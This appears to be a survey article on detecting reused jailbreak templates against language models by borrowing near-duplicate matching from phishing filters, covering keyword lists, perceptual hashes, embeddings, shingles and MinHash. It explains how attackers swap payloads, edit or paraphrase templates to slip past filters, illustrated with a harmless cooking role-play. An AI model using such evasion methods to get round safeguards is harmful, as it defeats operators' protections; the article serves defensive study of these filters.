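# Near-duplicate detection for reused jailbreak templates: can similarity matching of the kind used on email catch reworded attacks?

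## What is a reused jailbreak template, and why do keyword filters miss it?

Near-duplicate detection finds items that are identical except for small differences. Search engines use it to drop repeated web pages, and the operator of an AI system can use it to check whether a new prompt is an old attack with a few words changed.

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt. Developers train commercial models to refuse certain requests, such as help making a weapon, and most add checks outside the model, such as input and output filters. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make the model answer a request it was trained to refuse.

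How much effort a jailbreak takes now depends heavily on the model. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same attacks against four leading models. It estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or hacking. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 and above $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which withstood everything FAR.AI tried. Those two models may still be breakable, since the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute records vulnerabilities in every system its staff tested, although the expert effort needed differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart. More important for reuse than the prices, the building blocks of some of FAR.AI's successful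 attacks came from public forums and code repositories, where anyone could find them in about fifteen minutes.

### Template and payload

A reusable jailbreak combines a template, text that stays the same from one use to the next, with a payload, the harmful request. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) write the prompt as e ∥ p, an exploit (their word for the template) joined to a payload. Much of their material comes from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted and voted on jailbreaks in 2023. Each of the 76 templates they kept from the site has a marked slot where the user pastes a request, changing nothing else. *JailbreakLens* (2024) had already reported that most collections of jailbreak prompts divide them into questions and templates.

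Reusing a template saves attackers effort. As Piet and colleagues point out, a jailbreak built around a single request is of no use for the next one. A good template can be shared on a forum and used by people who could never have written it.

Not every jailbreak divides cleanly into a template and a request. Piet and colleagues threw out 1,036 of the 2,674 supposed jailbreaks in one collection because they were long role-plays written for one purpose, with no place to put a different request. Encoding also complicates the division. *RePD* (2024) distinguishes templates that carry the request in plain words from those that carry it in another form, such as a second language or Base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. When both parts exist, software can usually separate them. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, did so with 95% accuracy after Piet and colleagues gave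 it a few examples.

### Four degrees of change

An attacker who reuses a template can change it a little or a lot. The table below shows examples of small to large changes, using a role-play template with a harmless cooking question in place of a real attack.

| Degree of change | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | You are Marta, the head cook on an old sailing ship. Stay in character and answer as Marta would. A sailor asks: how long should I boil an egg? |
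| Payload swap | You are Marta, the head cook on an old sailing ship. Stay in character and answer as Marta would. A sailor asks: how do I stop rice from sticking? |
| Edited copy | You are Marta, the chief cook on an old sailing ship. Remain in character and reply as Marta would. A sailor asks: how long should I boil an egg? |
| Paraphrase | Picture yourself in charge of the galley of a tall ship, long ago. Your name is Marta, and you speak only as she would. One of the crew wants to know the right time for a boiled egg. |
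| Same strategy | Write the next scene of a radio play. Osman has kept a mountain bakery for thirty years. A customer comes in, worried about breakfast, and Osman explains how long to boil an egg. |

In a payload swap, the template stays the same word for word and only the request changes. An edited copy keeps most of the wording, and here 26 of the 29 words match the original. A paraphrase keeps the meaning and the plan (Marta, the ship, the instruction to speak as she would) but little of the wording. The radio play shares only the original's trick of giving the question to an invented person and asking for that person's answer.

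Payload swaps and edited copies count as near-duplicates, but a paraphrase does not, even if a human reader can easily see the relation. A newly written text with the same strategy is even less similar to the original. Detection methods should be judged by which of these four kinds of change they can still catch.

All four have counterparts in real attacks. *Beyond Fixed and Dynamic Prompts* (2025) describes fixed templates, in which only the request varies, and dynamic templates, in which a generator writes new text around each request and may change the vocabulary, framing and sentence structure together. Fixed templates produce payload swaps, and dynamic ones produce paraphrases and new texts, though the rewritten prompt sometimes loses or weakens the harmful request.

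### How a keyword filter works

A keyword filter blocks any prompt that contains an entry on its list. The large cloud companies sell ready-made ones. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*, a manual page for Amazon's model-hosting service, describes a filter that checks prompts and responses for exact matches with up to 10,000 entries, each a word or a phrase of up to three words. AWS suggests it for blocking profanity and competitors' names, a simpler task than stopping jailbreaks. Microsoft also allows 10,000 terms, and its software reports where in the text the match occurred. In Microsoft's *Use a blocklist in Azure OpenAI*, an entry can be an exact phrase or a regular expression, which is a pattern that covers several spellings or wordings.

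The trade outlet SC Media reports that OWASP, a software security foundation, advises filtering prompts for known risky keywords and patterns. This advice has some basis. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) looked for words that set jailbreaks apart from ordinary prompts and found that references to company policy and to the developers' goals for the model stood out.

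If a defender who has seen the Marta prompt adds "stay in character" to the list, the filter will stop the original and every payload swap. It will still miss the edited copy, which uses "remain" instead of "stay".

The defender can write a regular expression that accepts "stay", "remain" or "keep" before "in character". That catches the edited copy but misses the paraphrase, which doesn't contain the phrase in any form. Listing the single word "character" still misses the paraphrase and the radio play, and it also blocks a student who asks which character speaks first in *Hamlet*. Listing a word from the payload, such as "egg", works no better, because it misses the question about rice and blocks everybody who wants a cake recipe. If the attacker has encoded the request, the filter can't match the word at all.

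Looser matching rules do not solve this problem. The help page *Denied words*, for a chatbot product, gives the example of a filter for "crypto" that ignores capitals and punctuation. It matches "CRYPTO" and "crypto!" but not "cryptography" or "encrypt". Matching parts of words would catch more variants, but also more harmless text.

Piet and colleagues came close to field-testing a keyword filter when they used one to help label their data. They had noticed that a few stock phrases recurred in universal jailbreaks, so they used regular expressions to find the prompts that contained them. The patterns matched 318 prompts, of which 223 proved on inspection to be universal jailbreaks. The team then read the remaining 1,320 prompts by hand and found 715 more, so the patterns had caught 24% of the total. A security team building a filter would have written a longer list and done better, but its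 filter would also have had to handle ordinary traffic. The 95 wrong matches came from prompts already tagged as jailbreaks, so they don't show how often the same patterns would match homework questions.

There is better evidence on the false alarms caused by reacting to single words. *InjecGuard* (2024) introduced NotInject, a test set of 339 harmless sentences containing words that are unusually common in prompt injections, a related kind of attack that tries to override a system's instructions. Of these sentences, 113 contain one such word, 113 contain two and 113 contain three. A keyword filter with those words on its list would block all 339. Trained classifiers do much better, but some still flag harmless sentences. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the guard model Granite wrongly flagged 2 of the sentences with one trigger word (1.77%) and 12 of those with three (10.62%). Two other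 guard models, LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma, flagged none.

People also ask innocent questions about harmful subjects. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) gives the example of a shopkeeper asking which shoplifting methods to look out for, and notes that vocabulary-based detectors often flag such prompts as attacks.

Email filters face a similar problem when senders reuse one kit but keep changing the wording. Some filters now compare how a whole message looks with how known bad messages look. The proposed jailbreak filter would likewise compare each new prompt as a whole with a reference set of known attacks, and block it if it resembles one closely enough.

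### Measuring a filter

"Strong enough" has to be a number, and that number is the threshold. The detector in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) shows the usual arrangement. Its reference set C holds 13,811 known jailbreak prompts. For a new prompt x the detector computes the similarity to every stored prompt c and keeps the highest value:

s(x) = max over c in C of similarity(x, c)

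The detector flags a prompt x if its similarity score s(x) is at least the threshold τ. The researchers chose τ by trying values on a separate set of labelled prompts. A lower τ catches attacks that differ more from the stored ones, but it also flags more harmless prompts that resemble them.

The detection rate is the share of attacks that a filter flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags. One threshold sets both rates, so neither is very informative alone. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested several filters on 417 harmful requests, without any jailbreak around them, and 417 harmless requests on the same topics. PromptGuard, a small classifier from Meta, flagged 100% of both sets, so it did no better on this test than a rule that blocks everything.

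Piet and colleagues got quite different results with PromptGuard. They set its threshold so that it flagged only 1% of harmless prompts, and it still caught 86.9% of jailbreaks. The threshold probably doesn't fully explain the difference. Their harmless prompts came from ordinary chatbot use, whereas Xin and colleagues wrote theirs to resemble harmful ones (a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved, for example). A false-alarm rate therefore depends on which harmless prompts the testers chose.

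On a single data set, a detector that Piet and colleagues trained on one month of prompts caught 98.0% of jailbreaks at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and 95.8% at a rate of 0.1%. The lower false-alarm rate may be well worth the 2.2-point drop in detection, because harmless prompts vastly outnumber attacks. Xin and colleagues measured a detection rate of 96% and a false-alarm rate of 6% for Meta's LlamaGuard. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, a filter with those rates would block about sixty harmless prompts for every attack it caught. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would block about one.

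Many studies instead report the attack success rate, the share of attacks that still obtain a harmful answer with the defence in place. This rate depends on how studies measure it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the judge of whether an answer is harmful may be a person, another model or a program that looks for set phrases. The number of tries also matters. If an attack has a 10% chance of working on each try, and the tries are independent, it will work at least once in ten tries 65% of the time. One study could therefore report 10% and another 65% for the same attack on the same model.

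The attack success rate is also not the same as the share of attacks that the filter missed, because an undetected attack still has to work on the model. Xin and colleagues used AutoDAN, which automatically generates jailbreaks through repeated small variations, against Meta's Llama-2. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged neither the prompt nor the answer in 57% of the attacks. Only 17% drew a harmful answer even with no filter, so the success rate with the filter could be at most 17%. Against Mistral-7B, a much more compliant model, 98% of attacks succeeded without a filter and 37% passed the filter. The success rate with the filter must therefore be between 35% and 37%, which means that nearly every attack the filter missed drew a harmful answer.

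A detector may mostly miss attacks that fail to obtain a harmful answer, which matter least. Piet and colleagues built a monitor that starts from prompts whose answers look harmful, removes the specific request, and tests whether the remaining template also gets a model to answer other harmful requests. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts and 95.9% of those that had obtained a harmful answer.

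## How do email filters recognise a reused kit by its appearance?

Phishing means sending fake messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money. Many senders work from a kit, a package of software and ready-made designs. Kits let people with little technical skill run large campaigns (*An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild*, 2026).

Rewording a kit's email takes little effort. Shukla and Mirzaei (2024) note in *Different Victims, Same Layout* that some kits rephrase parts of the message for the sender to get past keyword filters. The appearance is harder to change because the logo, colours and layout make the fake convincing.

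Phishing pages match each other in appearance far more often than in code. Çolhak, Demirkıran and colleagues (2026) collected 67,502 scans of phishing and legitimate pages for *PhiShark2026*. On sites with their own domain names, 50.6% of the phishing screenshots exactly matched another screenshot in the collection, against 8.9% of the legitimate ones. Only 3.9% of the phishing pages had HTML (the code that a browser turns into a page) that exactly matched another page's. Some of the screenshot matches mean little, because any two blank pages look the same. When the team counted only pages that shared both a screenshot and a site icon with a page on another domain, the shares fell to 32.7% for phishing and 2.1% for legitimate pages.

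An exact comparison of two images fails if one pixel differs, and changing the name in a kit email's greeting changes many pixels. A filter therefore needs to measure how similar the images are.

### Perceptual hashes

A perceptual hash is a short code computed from an image, and images that look alike usually have similar codes. *Duplicate image detection with perceptual hashing in Python* (2017) describes one of the simplest, the difference hash, which Neal Krawetz developed for examining photographs. A program shrinks the image to a few pixels, turns it grey, and records whether each pixel is lighter or darker than its neighbour. To compare two images, it counts the bits (ones and zeros) that differ between their codes.

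The table below shows the method applied to an image of four columns and three rows. Each number is a pixel's brightness, from 0 for black to 255 for white. The program goes along each row from left to right and writes 1 if the next pixel is lighter than the current one and 0 if it is darker.

| Image | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Hash | Bits that differ from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40, 60, 200, 210 | 220, 180, 90, 120 | 230, 235, 150, 140 | 111 001 100 | 0 |
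| Brighter copy | 60, 80, 220, 230 | 240, 200, 110, 140 | 250, 255, 170, 160 | 111 001 100 | 0 |
| Copy with one detail changed | 40, 60, 200, 210 | 220, 180, 130, 120 | 230, 235, 150, 140 | 111 000 100 | 1 |
| Unrelated image | 150, 90, 170, 80 | 200, 60, 100, 180 | 70, 190, 110, 160 | 010 011 101 | 4 |

Brightening the image changes all twelve pixels but none of the bits, because the hash records only which of two neighbouring pixels is lighter. Changing a detail flips one bit. The unrelated image differs in four of the nine bits, about as many as expected by chance.

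Nine bits are too few to tell many images apart. The full version shrinks the image to nine pixels by nine and compares neighbouring pixels along the rows and down the columns, which gives 128 bits. The travel site Jetsetter used it to find duplicates among more than 200,000 photographs. Its programmers counted two photographs as duplicates if their hashes differed in at most two bits. When they allowed four or five, visibly different photographs began to match.

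VMware's *Phishing Detection Using Perceptual Hashes* explains another common method, pHash, which uses coarse patterns of light and dark. The program shrinks a screenshot to 32 by 32 grey pixels and applies the discrete cosine transform, which describes the image as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns. It then turns the 64 coarsest patterns into a 64-digit hash, writing 1 for each pattern that is stronger than average and 0 for each that is weaker. Words are illegible at 32 by 32 pixels, so rewording an email affects the hash mainly where it changes the shape of a paragraph.

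VMware's security system encountered about 1,500 phishing addresses a day, but their pages had only 500 different appearances. One stored hash of a page's appearance could therefore cover three addresses on average, even if the attacker had moved the page or rewritten its code.

A small test of pHash on phishing pages adds little to this. In *PhishSnap*, Minhaz, Meem and Hossain (2025) compared pages with 500 stored hashes of genuine login pages and reported a detection rate of 78%, with 76% of the flagged pages being phishing. Those two figures give a combined score of 0.77, but they reported 0.82. Their decision rule, as printed, also labels a page safe if it closely matches a genuine login page, so it would label a good fake safe.

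### Image embeddings

Perceptual hashes compare images position by position. If a sender adds two lines to the first paragraph of an email, everything below moves down and many bits of the hash may change, even though a person would recognise the design at once.

An image embedding usually copes better with such shifts. A trained model turns the image into a list of numbers, often several hundred, and gives similar images similar lists. A program can then treat each list as an arrow in space and measure the angle between two of them:

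similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and falls as they diverge. OpenAI trained its CLIP model on pictures paired with captions, so its embeddings reflect what a picture shows as well as where its light and dark areas lie. But embeddings take more computing than hashes, and an analyst can't tell from the numbers why two emails matched.

### How Pisco matches emails

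Shukla and Mirzaei built a prototype called Pisco for a commercial email security product. It applies image embeddings, rather than perceptual hashes, to email.

Pisco first removes banners, such as the security warnings that a company's mail system adds at the top of a message. Otherwise two copies of the same email could look different just because they went to different companies. Pisco then opens the message in Thunderbird, an ordinary email program, on a virtual screen and takes a screenshot once everything has loaded. The screenshot leaves out invisible text, which phishing emails routinely include to confuse filters, according to *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

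Next, Pisco evens out the image's brightness, sharpens its edges, and crops out the email header and empty margins. CLIP turns the cleaned image into an embedding, and a database called Milvus searches for the stored embeddings nearest to it. If the new email closely resembles known spam, Pisco flags it. The operator can decide what counts as close enough by setting a similarity threshold or by sorting the stored emails into clusters of lookalikes.

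Shukla and Mirzaei ran the prototype on about 116,000 emails from April 2024 and obtained 20,215 clusters. Of these, 3,390 held a single email that matched no other. The paper reports this as 2.92%, which is the share of emails; it is about 17% of clusters. The other 16,825 clusters averaged between six and seven emails each.

They inspected all the clusters by hand and found no email grouped with others it didn't resemble. That is good evidence that the embeddings capture layout. But a filter has to separate harmful mail from harmless mail, and the study doesn't report a detection rate on new attacks or a false-alarm rate on legitimate mail. A shop's order confirmations also share a layout, and a good forgery will resemble them, so a filter that stored the forgery might block the shop's real emails.

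The results also don't show how long kits stay in use. Shukla and Mirzaei write that emails in some clusters arrived over weeks or "sometimes even months", although the data they describe cover only one month. They did not test what happens when a sender changes the design to avoid a match.

Pisco also skipped emails without visual elements, and the paper does not report how many there were. Among the 2.9 million distinct phishing emails that Park and colleagues analysed, only 6.5% carried images inside the message or as attachments. Pisco could probably handle a larger share, because the 6.5% excludes pictures that load from the web, and an email can have a recognisable layout without any picture. However, a few lines of plain text have very few visual features for an image matcher to compare.

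### Tests on real phishing pages

Researchers have tested visual matching much more thoroughly on web pages than on emails. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran seven detectors on real phishing pages they had collected between July 2021 and July 2023. They sorted the pages into 4,190 groups of lookalikes and took at most 1,000 from each so a few popular designs wouldn't dominate the results. This left 451,514 pages imitating 270 brands. They measured false alarms on 2,500 archived pages from 100 popular legitimate sites.

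These detectors take the opposite approach to Pisco, looking for imitations of the genuine logos or pages in their reference sets. Some also check whether the web address belongs to the brand.

| Detector | What it compares | Phishing pages flagged | Legitimate pages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhishIntention | Logo, with a check for a login form | 52.2% | 0% |
| Phishpedia | Logo | 61.0% | 16.2% |
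| Involution | Logo | 64.0% | 4.0% |
| PhishZoo | Logo against the whole screenshot | 78.3% | 93.9% |
| VisualPhishNet | Whole screenshot | 40.1% | 13.5% |
| EMD | Whole screenshot | 29.5% | 26.4% |
| DynaPhish | Logo, with a web search | 22.0% | 0% |

DynaPhish relies on slow and costly web searches, so Ji and colleagues tried it on only 4,190 of the phishing pages, one from each group. PhishZoo has the highest detection rate in the table, but it also flagged nearly every legitimate page. The two detectors that compare whole screenshots, as Pisco does, did badly, and one of them, EMD, was barely more likely to flag a phishing page than a legitimate one.

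In a sample of 1,000 phishing pages that EMD missed, 93.4% scored at least 0.90, just under its threshold of 0.94. A lower threshold would have caught them, but EMD was already flagging a quarter of legitimate pages.

Pisco might do better than these figures suggest. Two emails from the same kit should look more alike than a fake login page and the genuine page it imitates, especially if the genuine site has since changed its design. Outdated references were a large part of the logo detectors' problem. After Ji and colleagues added newer logos to the reference set, Phishpedia's detection rate on brands it had references for rose from 74.5% to 88.0%.

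A reference set of brands would also have to be much larger for email than for web pages. Park and colleagues found that the 100 most imitated companies account for 43.8% of the phishing emails that pose as a company, while earlier studies had found that the top 100 brands cover over 90% of phishing pages. Pisco stores known attacks instead, so it needs no list of brands, but it can recognise a design only after someone has identified an earlier email that used it.

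Ji and colleagues also altered the logos on screenshots of 110 brands' sites, for example by recolouring, blurring or removing them. They paired the altered screenshots with misspelt versions of the real web addresses. Phishpedia flagged 67.7% of the pages with the original logo, 17.9% with a recoloured one and 11.4% with the logo removed. Across all thirteen kinds of visible change, it flagged 53.0%.

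Altering the logo had little effect on the whole-screenshot detectors, since a logo covers only a small part of a page. EMD flagged 48.8% of the altered pages, compared with 50.0% of the originals. But the originals were genuine pages, so every one that EMD flagged was a false alarm, which happened because EMD does not check the web address. An email filter that matched on layout alone could also flag genuine mail. Checking the sender's domain as well would help, as checking the web address does for some of the logo detectors.

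### Following a kit as it changes

Security analysts also use visual similarity to group related attacks. *A Case Study of a Phishing Cluster Targeting German Universities* (2026) describes a search that began with one known phishing site. By looking for pages with a similar appearance and for hosting domains they had already seen, the researchers found related sites going back to 2020. The attackers had aimed tailored emails at 14% of all German universities. A false match does less harm here than in a filter because an analyst can discard it. The researchers, for example, dropped pages that had no form for collecting passwords.

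Grouping by a single feature is easy to defeat. *EPhishCADE* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) discusses an earlier method that linked phishing sites if enough of their files were identical. Changing one character in a file breaks that file's match. Its own system combines the structure of a page with other clues, including its text and the network addresses behind it. *Web Phishing Net (WPN)* (2025) avoids the slow process of comparing every page with every other by using locality-sensitive hashing, which puts items that are probably similar into the same bucket. The program then needs to compare only items that share a bucket.

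A more revealing study follows emails that had already beaten commercial filters. Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, in *Beyond Isolated Phishing Emails*, collected 721 of them at five organisations between March 2024 and August 2025. They compared each pair of emails on 17 features, such as the message text, the date, the code of the linked page, and perceptual hashes of the images on that page. For each pair they sorted the 17 similarities from highest to lowest, z₁ to z₁₇, and took a weighted average:

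S = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₇z₁₇

The five highest similarities count more than the rest, whichever features they come from, so one pair of emails may match in images and page text and another in code and web addresses. The researchers linked two emails if their S exceeded 0.82, and grouped all emails connected by a chain of links into one cluster.

The ten largest clusters held 92.1% of the emails. The biggest held 291 and ran for 460 days, during which the attackers disguised the page's code more and more heavily. Its first and last emails had a similarity of only 0.39. A filter that had stored just the first email would have missed the last one, but a filter that added each new email it caught to its reference set might have kept up with the changes.

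Chaining can join unrelated attacks through a series of weak resemblances. With the threshold at 0.57 or below, all 721 emails fell into one cluster. Boulila and colleagues chose 0.82 because the clusters stayed stable around that value, but they had no independent record of which emails belonged together. Images were only one of 17 features, so the results don't show how well appearance alone would have identified the reused kit.

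### Deliberate attempts to avoid a match

The changes kit users make for convenience may be milder than those made by someone trying to defeat a perceptual hash. In *Double Down on Defense*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested eight hashes computed by trained models. Their simulated attacker made changes too small for a person to notice, so that a copy of a stored image would no longer match it. The attacker succeeded on average 98.6% of the time with full knowledge of the hash and its threshold, and 20.6% of the time without access to the hash model's internals.

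Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) found that three widely used hashes, PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash, were significantly resistant to evasion, contrary to earlier studies. They attributed this partly to random variation in the hashes. Sun and colleagues got less favourable results, but they tested different hashes, so the two papers don't directly contradict each other. Still, the gap between Sun and colleagues' two figures is a strong reason for a defender to keep the details of a matcher secret.

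Sun and colleagues also propose a defence, which cut the two success rates to 11.8% and 1.3%. The filter compares several slightly noisy versions of both images and takes the majority result. The owner of the original image also adds an invisible adjustment before publishing it, which makes later copies easier to match. An email filter could adopt only the noisy comparisons, because the originals in its reference set come from the attackers.

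Phishers also have more freedom than the attacker in these tests, because a new email only has to fool the recipient, not look the same as the old one. A language model can produce a new design in moments. However, *PhishGen* (2026) examined phishing pages written by a range of language models and found that 73.0% of the screenshots fell into the models' dominant visual clusters, so an attacker who asks a model for a new page may well get one that looks much like the last.

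## How much rewording can a text fingerprint survive?

A text fingerprint is a short code computed from a text's characters or words. Texts that share most of their wording get similar fingerprints, much as images that look alike get similar perceptual hashes. An ordinary checksum can't measure this similarity because changing one letter produces a completely different code.

Spam filtering was an early use of text fingerprints. *Detecting Near-Duplicates for Web Crawling* (Manku, Jain and Das Sarma, 2007) describes a filter that relied on spammers sending the same message in bulk with small variations. It built on an older method that deleted every word outside a chosen vocabulary and computed one fingerprint from the rest. Two texts matched only if their fingerprints were identical, so changing one word from the vocabulary could break the match. The spam filter therefore computed a fingerprint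 for each of several randomly chosen vocabularies and required most of the fingerprints to match.

### Shingles and Jaccard similarity

Later fingerprints draw heavily on Broder's *On the resemblance and containment of documents*, which describes a way to find web pages that are roughly the same. A program first removes capitalization, punctuation and formatting, so changing those has no effect. It then lists all the overlapping runs of w consecutive words, which Broder called shingles. The sentence "a rose is a rose is a rose" has five four-word shingles, three of them distinct. The simpler version of the method counts each distinct shingle once.

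The Jaccard similarity of two texts A and B is the number of shingles found in both, divided by the number found in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The result is 1 if the two texts have the same shingles and 0 if they share none. The table below compares the original prompt about Marta, the ship's cook, with its four variants.

| Variant | Three-word shingles in both | Three-word shingles in either | Jaccard similarity | Jaccard similarity using single words |
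|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payload swap | 21 | 33 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Edited copy | 18 | 36 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Paraphrase | 0 | 63 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Same strategy (radio play) | 1 | 57 | 0.02 | 0.19 |

The edited copy has three new words out of 29, but each changes three shingles, so a third of the shingles are lost. The paraphrase shares no three-word run with the original. The radio play scores slightly higher than the paraphrase because it contains "boil an egg", which is part of the payload, not the template.

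Comparing single words raises the paraphrase's similarity score to 0.22, but much of that comes from words such as "the", "a" and "and", which an innocent prompt would also contain. *Finding Similar Items*, a chapter of *Mining of Massive Datasets*, recommends making shingles long enough that any given shingle is unlikely to appear in any given document. It suggests five characters for emails and nine for long documents such as research articles. Longer shingles produce fewer chance matches, but rewording disrupts more of them, since changing one word can alter up to w shingles when each is w words long.

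Broder also defined a second measure, containment, which suits jailbreak templates better than Jaccard similarity does. The containment of A in B is the share of A's shingles that also occur in B:

c(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A|

If a defender stores a template without any payload, its containment in every payload swap is 1, however long the new request is. The Marta template has 20 three-word shingles before the question begins. All 20 appear in the payload swap, and 11 appear in the edited copy, so the template's containment there is 0.55. But a harmless prompt that quotes the template, perhaps to ask what it does, also has a containment of 1.

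### MinHash

Comparing full lists of shingles is slow when there are many long texts. MinHash replaces each list with a short signature, and a program can compare two signatures to estimate the Jaccard similarity of the original lists.

If we shuffle the 36 different shingles in the original Marta prompt and its edited copy into a random order, each is equally likely to be at the top. We then note which shingle comes first for each text. If the top shingle is one of the 18 that both texts contain, it comes first for both, so the two texts match. If only one text contains it, the other text's first shingle is further down, so they don't match. The chance of a match is therefore 18/36, which is the Jaccard similarity.

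The same argument works for any two texts. If x shingles occur in both and y occur in only one, the first shingle is shared with probability x/(x + y), which is by definition the Jaccard similarity. Shingles that occur in neither text don't affect this probability.

Real programs use a hash function instead of shuffling. The function gives each shingle a random-looking number, and the program keeps the smallest number for each text. Doing this with 100 different hash functions gives a signature of 100 numbers, and the share of positions at which two signatures agree estimates the similarity of the two texts. For a true similarity of 0.5, the estimate is typically off by about 0.05. Broder's own version keeps the several smallest numbers from a single ordering. He thought 100 samples reasonable and 200 more than enough.

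### Banding

Signatures are quick to compare, but a large collection has many pairs. *Finding Similar Items* gives the example of a million documents, which form half a trillion pairs. Comparing them all at a microsecond per pair would take almost six days.

Banding, a form of locality-sensitive hashing, avoids most of those comparisons. The program divides each signature into b bands of r numbers, and compares two texts only if they agree on every number in at least one band. For texts with similarity s, the chance of a match follows in four steps:

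1. Any one number agrees with probability s.
2. All r numbers in a band agree with probability s^r.
3. A band contains at least one disagreement with probability 1 − s^r, and all b bands do with probability (1 − s^r)^b.
4. At least one band agrees completely with probability 1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

With 20 bands of five numbers, the chance that two texts match in at least one band is 4.7% for a similarity of 0.3, 47% for 0.5 and 99.96% for 0.8. The chance rises fastest near a similarity of (1/b)^(1/r), where b is the number of bands and r is how many numbers each contains. Here that is about 0.55, and it acts as a soft threshold. Using more bands with fewer numbers in each would catch texts that are less similar, but would require more comparisons.

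A jailbreak filter may not need banding, because it compares one new prompt with a reference set rather than every text with every other. The semantic codebook described earlier held 13,811 known attacks. At the textbook's speed, comparing a prompt's signature with that many others takes about 14 milliseconds. Skipping banding also avoids the misses that occur when two similar texts have no matching band.

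### Changing only the payload

How well Jaccard similarity copes with a payload swap depends on the length of the template. Suppose an attacker takes a 500-word template that ends with a 15-word request, and replaces that request with another of 15 words. Each prompt has 515 words and so 513 three-word shingles. The 498 shingles that lie wholly within the template survive, and the rest change:

J = 498 / (513 + 513 − 498) = 498/528 ≈ 0.94

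With 20 bands of five, a match is practically certain. But if the template has only 30 words, each prompt has 43 shingles, of which 28 survive:

J = 28 / (43 + 43 − 28) = 28/58 ≈ 0.48

The chance of a match is then only about 41%, even though the attacker has not changed a word of the template. If both requests were 100 words long, the similarity would fall to 0.12, so a defender who compared whole prompts could miss an exact copy of a short template because the requests were long.

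Containment solves this, since all 28 of the template's shingles are still in the prompt. Broder warned that small samples give unreliable estimates of whether a very short document lies within a much longer one. However, a 30-word template is short enough for the filter to store all its shingles, rather than a sample, and look for each one in the prompt.

### Replacing words in the template

Edited copies are harder. Suppose an attacker replaces a share p of the words, chosen at random, with words that create no shingle found in the original. A three-word shingle survives only if all three of its words do, which happens with probability

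q = (1 − p)³

If both texts have n shingles, they share about qn of them, and together they have 2n − qn different ones. The similarity is therefore about

J ≈ q / (2 − q)

| Share of words replaced | Containment of the original (q) | Jaccard similarity | Chance of a match with 20 bands of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.86 | 0.75 | more than 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| 20% | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
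| 50% | 0.13 | 0.07 | about 1 in 38,000 |

The filter has a fair chance of catching a copy with one word in ten replaced, but it usually misses a copy with one in five replaced. Short prompts can differ from these averages. The edited Marta prompt, with about a tenth of its words replaced, scores 0.50 instead of 0.57 because no two edits fall within the same shingle.

The chance of a match depends on where the changes fall as well as how many there are. If an attacker rewrites one passage of 100 words in the middle of a 500-word template, 102 of its 498 shingles change, the similarity is 0.66 and the chance of a match is 93%. If the attacker scatters the same number of changes through the text, the similarity drops to 0.34 and the chance of a match to 9%. Someone who rewrites the opening scene of a role-play and leaves the rules alone is therefore much easier to catch than someone who swaps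 a synonym into every sentence.

A defender can improve these figures by using character shingles. Replacing a five-letter word in a 500-word text breaks nine five-character shingles, about 0.3% of the total, but three three-word shingles, or 0.6%. If every word had five letters, similarity by five-character shingles would be about 0.75 with a tenth of the words replaced, 0.56 with a fifth and 0.23 with half. Misspelling a word also breaks a smaller share of character shingles than of word shingles. But unrelated English texts have more character shingles in common, such as "the" with a space on either side, so the threshold would have to be higher.

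Lowering the threshold also helps, up to a point. Broder grouped more than 30 million web pages using a threshold of 50% and found 3.6 million clusters containing 12.3 million pages. Of these pages, 5.3 million were in clusters of identical pages and 7 million in clusters that included edited versions. At that threshold, a template with a tenth of its words replaced would still match, but one with a fifth replaced would not. A threshold of 30% would catch both. Whether a filter could use 30% without flagging too many harmless prompts depends on how much those prompts overlap with the stored attacks, and many people open an innocent role-play with the same stock phrases.

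No threshold would catch the Marta paraphrase, because its similarity is exactly 0. *Finding Similar Items* states that shingles measure similarity of characters, not of meaning. Replacing half the words in a text already brings its similarity close to 0, and a paraphrase usually changes the order of the sentences too.

Small edits can also accumulate, as they did over 460 days in the phishing emails. Broder notes that each version of a paper may be roughly the same as the one before, while version 100 is quite different from version 1.

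### SimHash

SimHash produces a smaller code, typically 64 bits, from a text's words or phrases. Charikar (2002), in *Similarity Estimation Techniques from Rounding Algorithms*, supplied the mathematics behind it. A program treats each text as an arrow, with one dimension for every possible word, and then picks a random direction. It writes 1 if the arrow points towards that direction and 0 if it points away. For two arrows u and v separated by an angle θ, measured in radians,

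Pr[the bits agree] = 1 − θ/π

Repeating this with 64 directions gives 64 bits, and the number of bits that differ between two items estimates the angle between their vectors. Since that angle also determines the cosine similarity used to compare image embeddings, SimHash can compress both embeddings and word counts.

Manku and colleagues describe a program that computes the fingerprint by hashing each word to a string of bits and keeping a running total for each bit position. It adds the word's weight to the total where the word's bit is 1 and subtracts the weight where the bit is 0. Positive totals become 1 in the final fingerprint and negative totals become 0.

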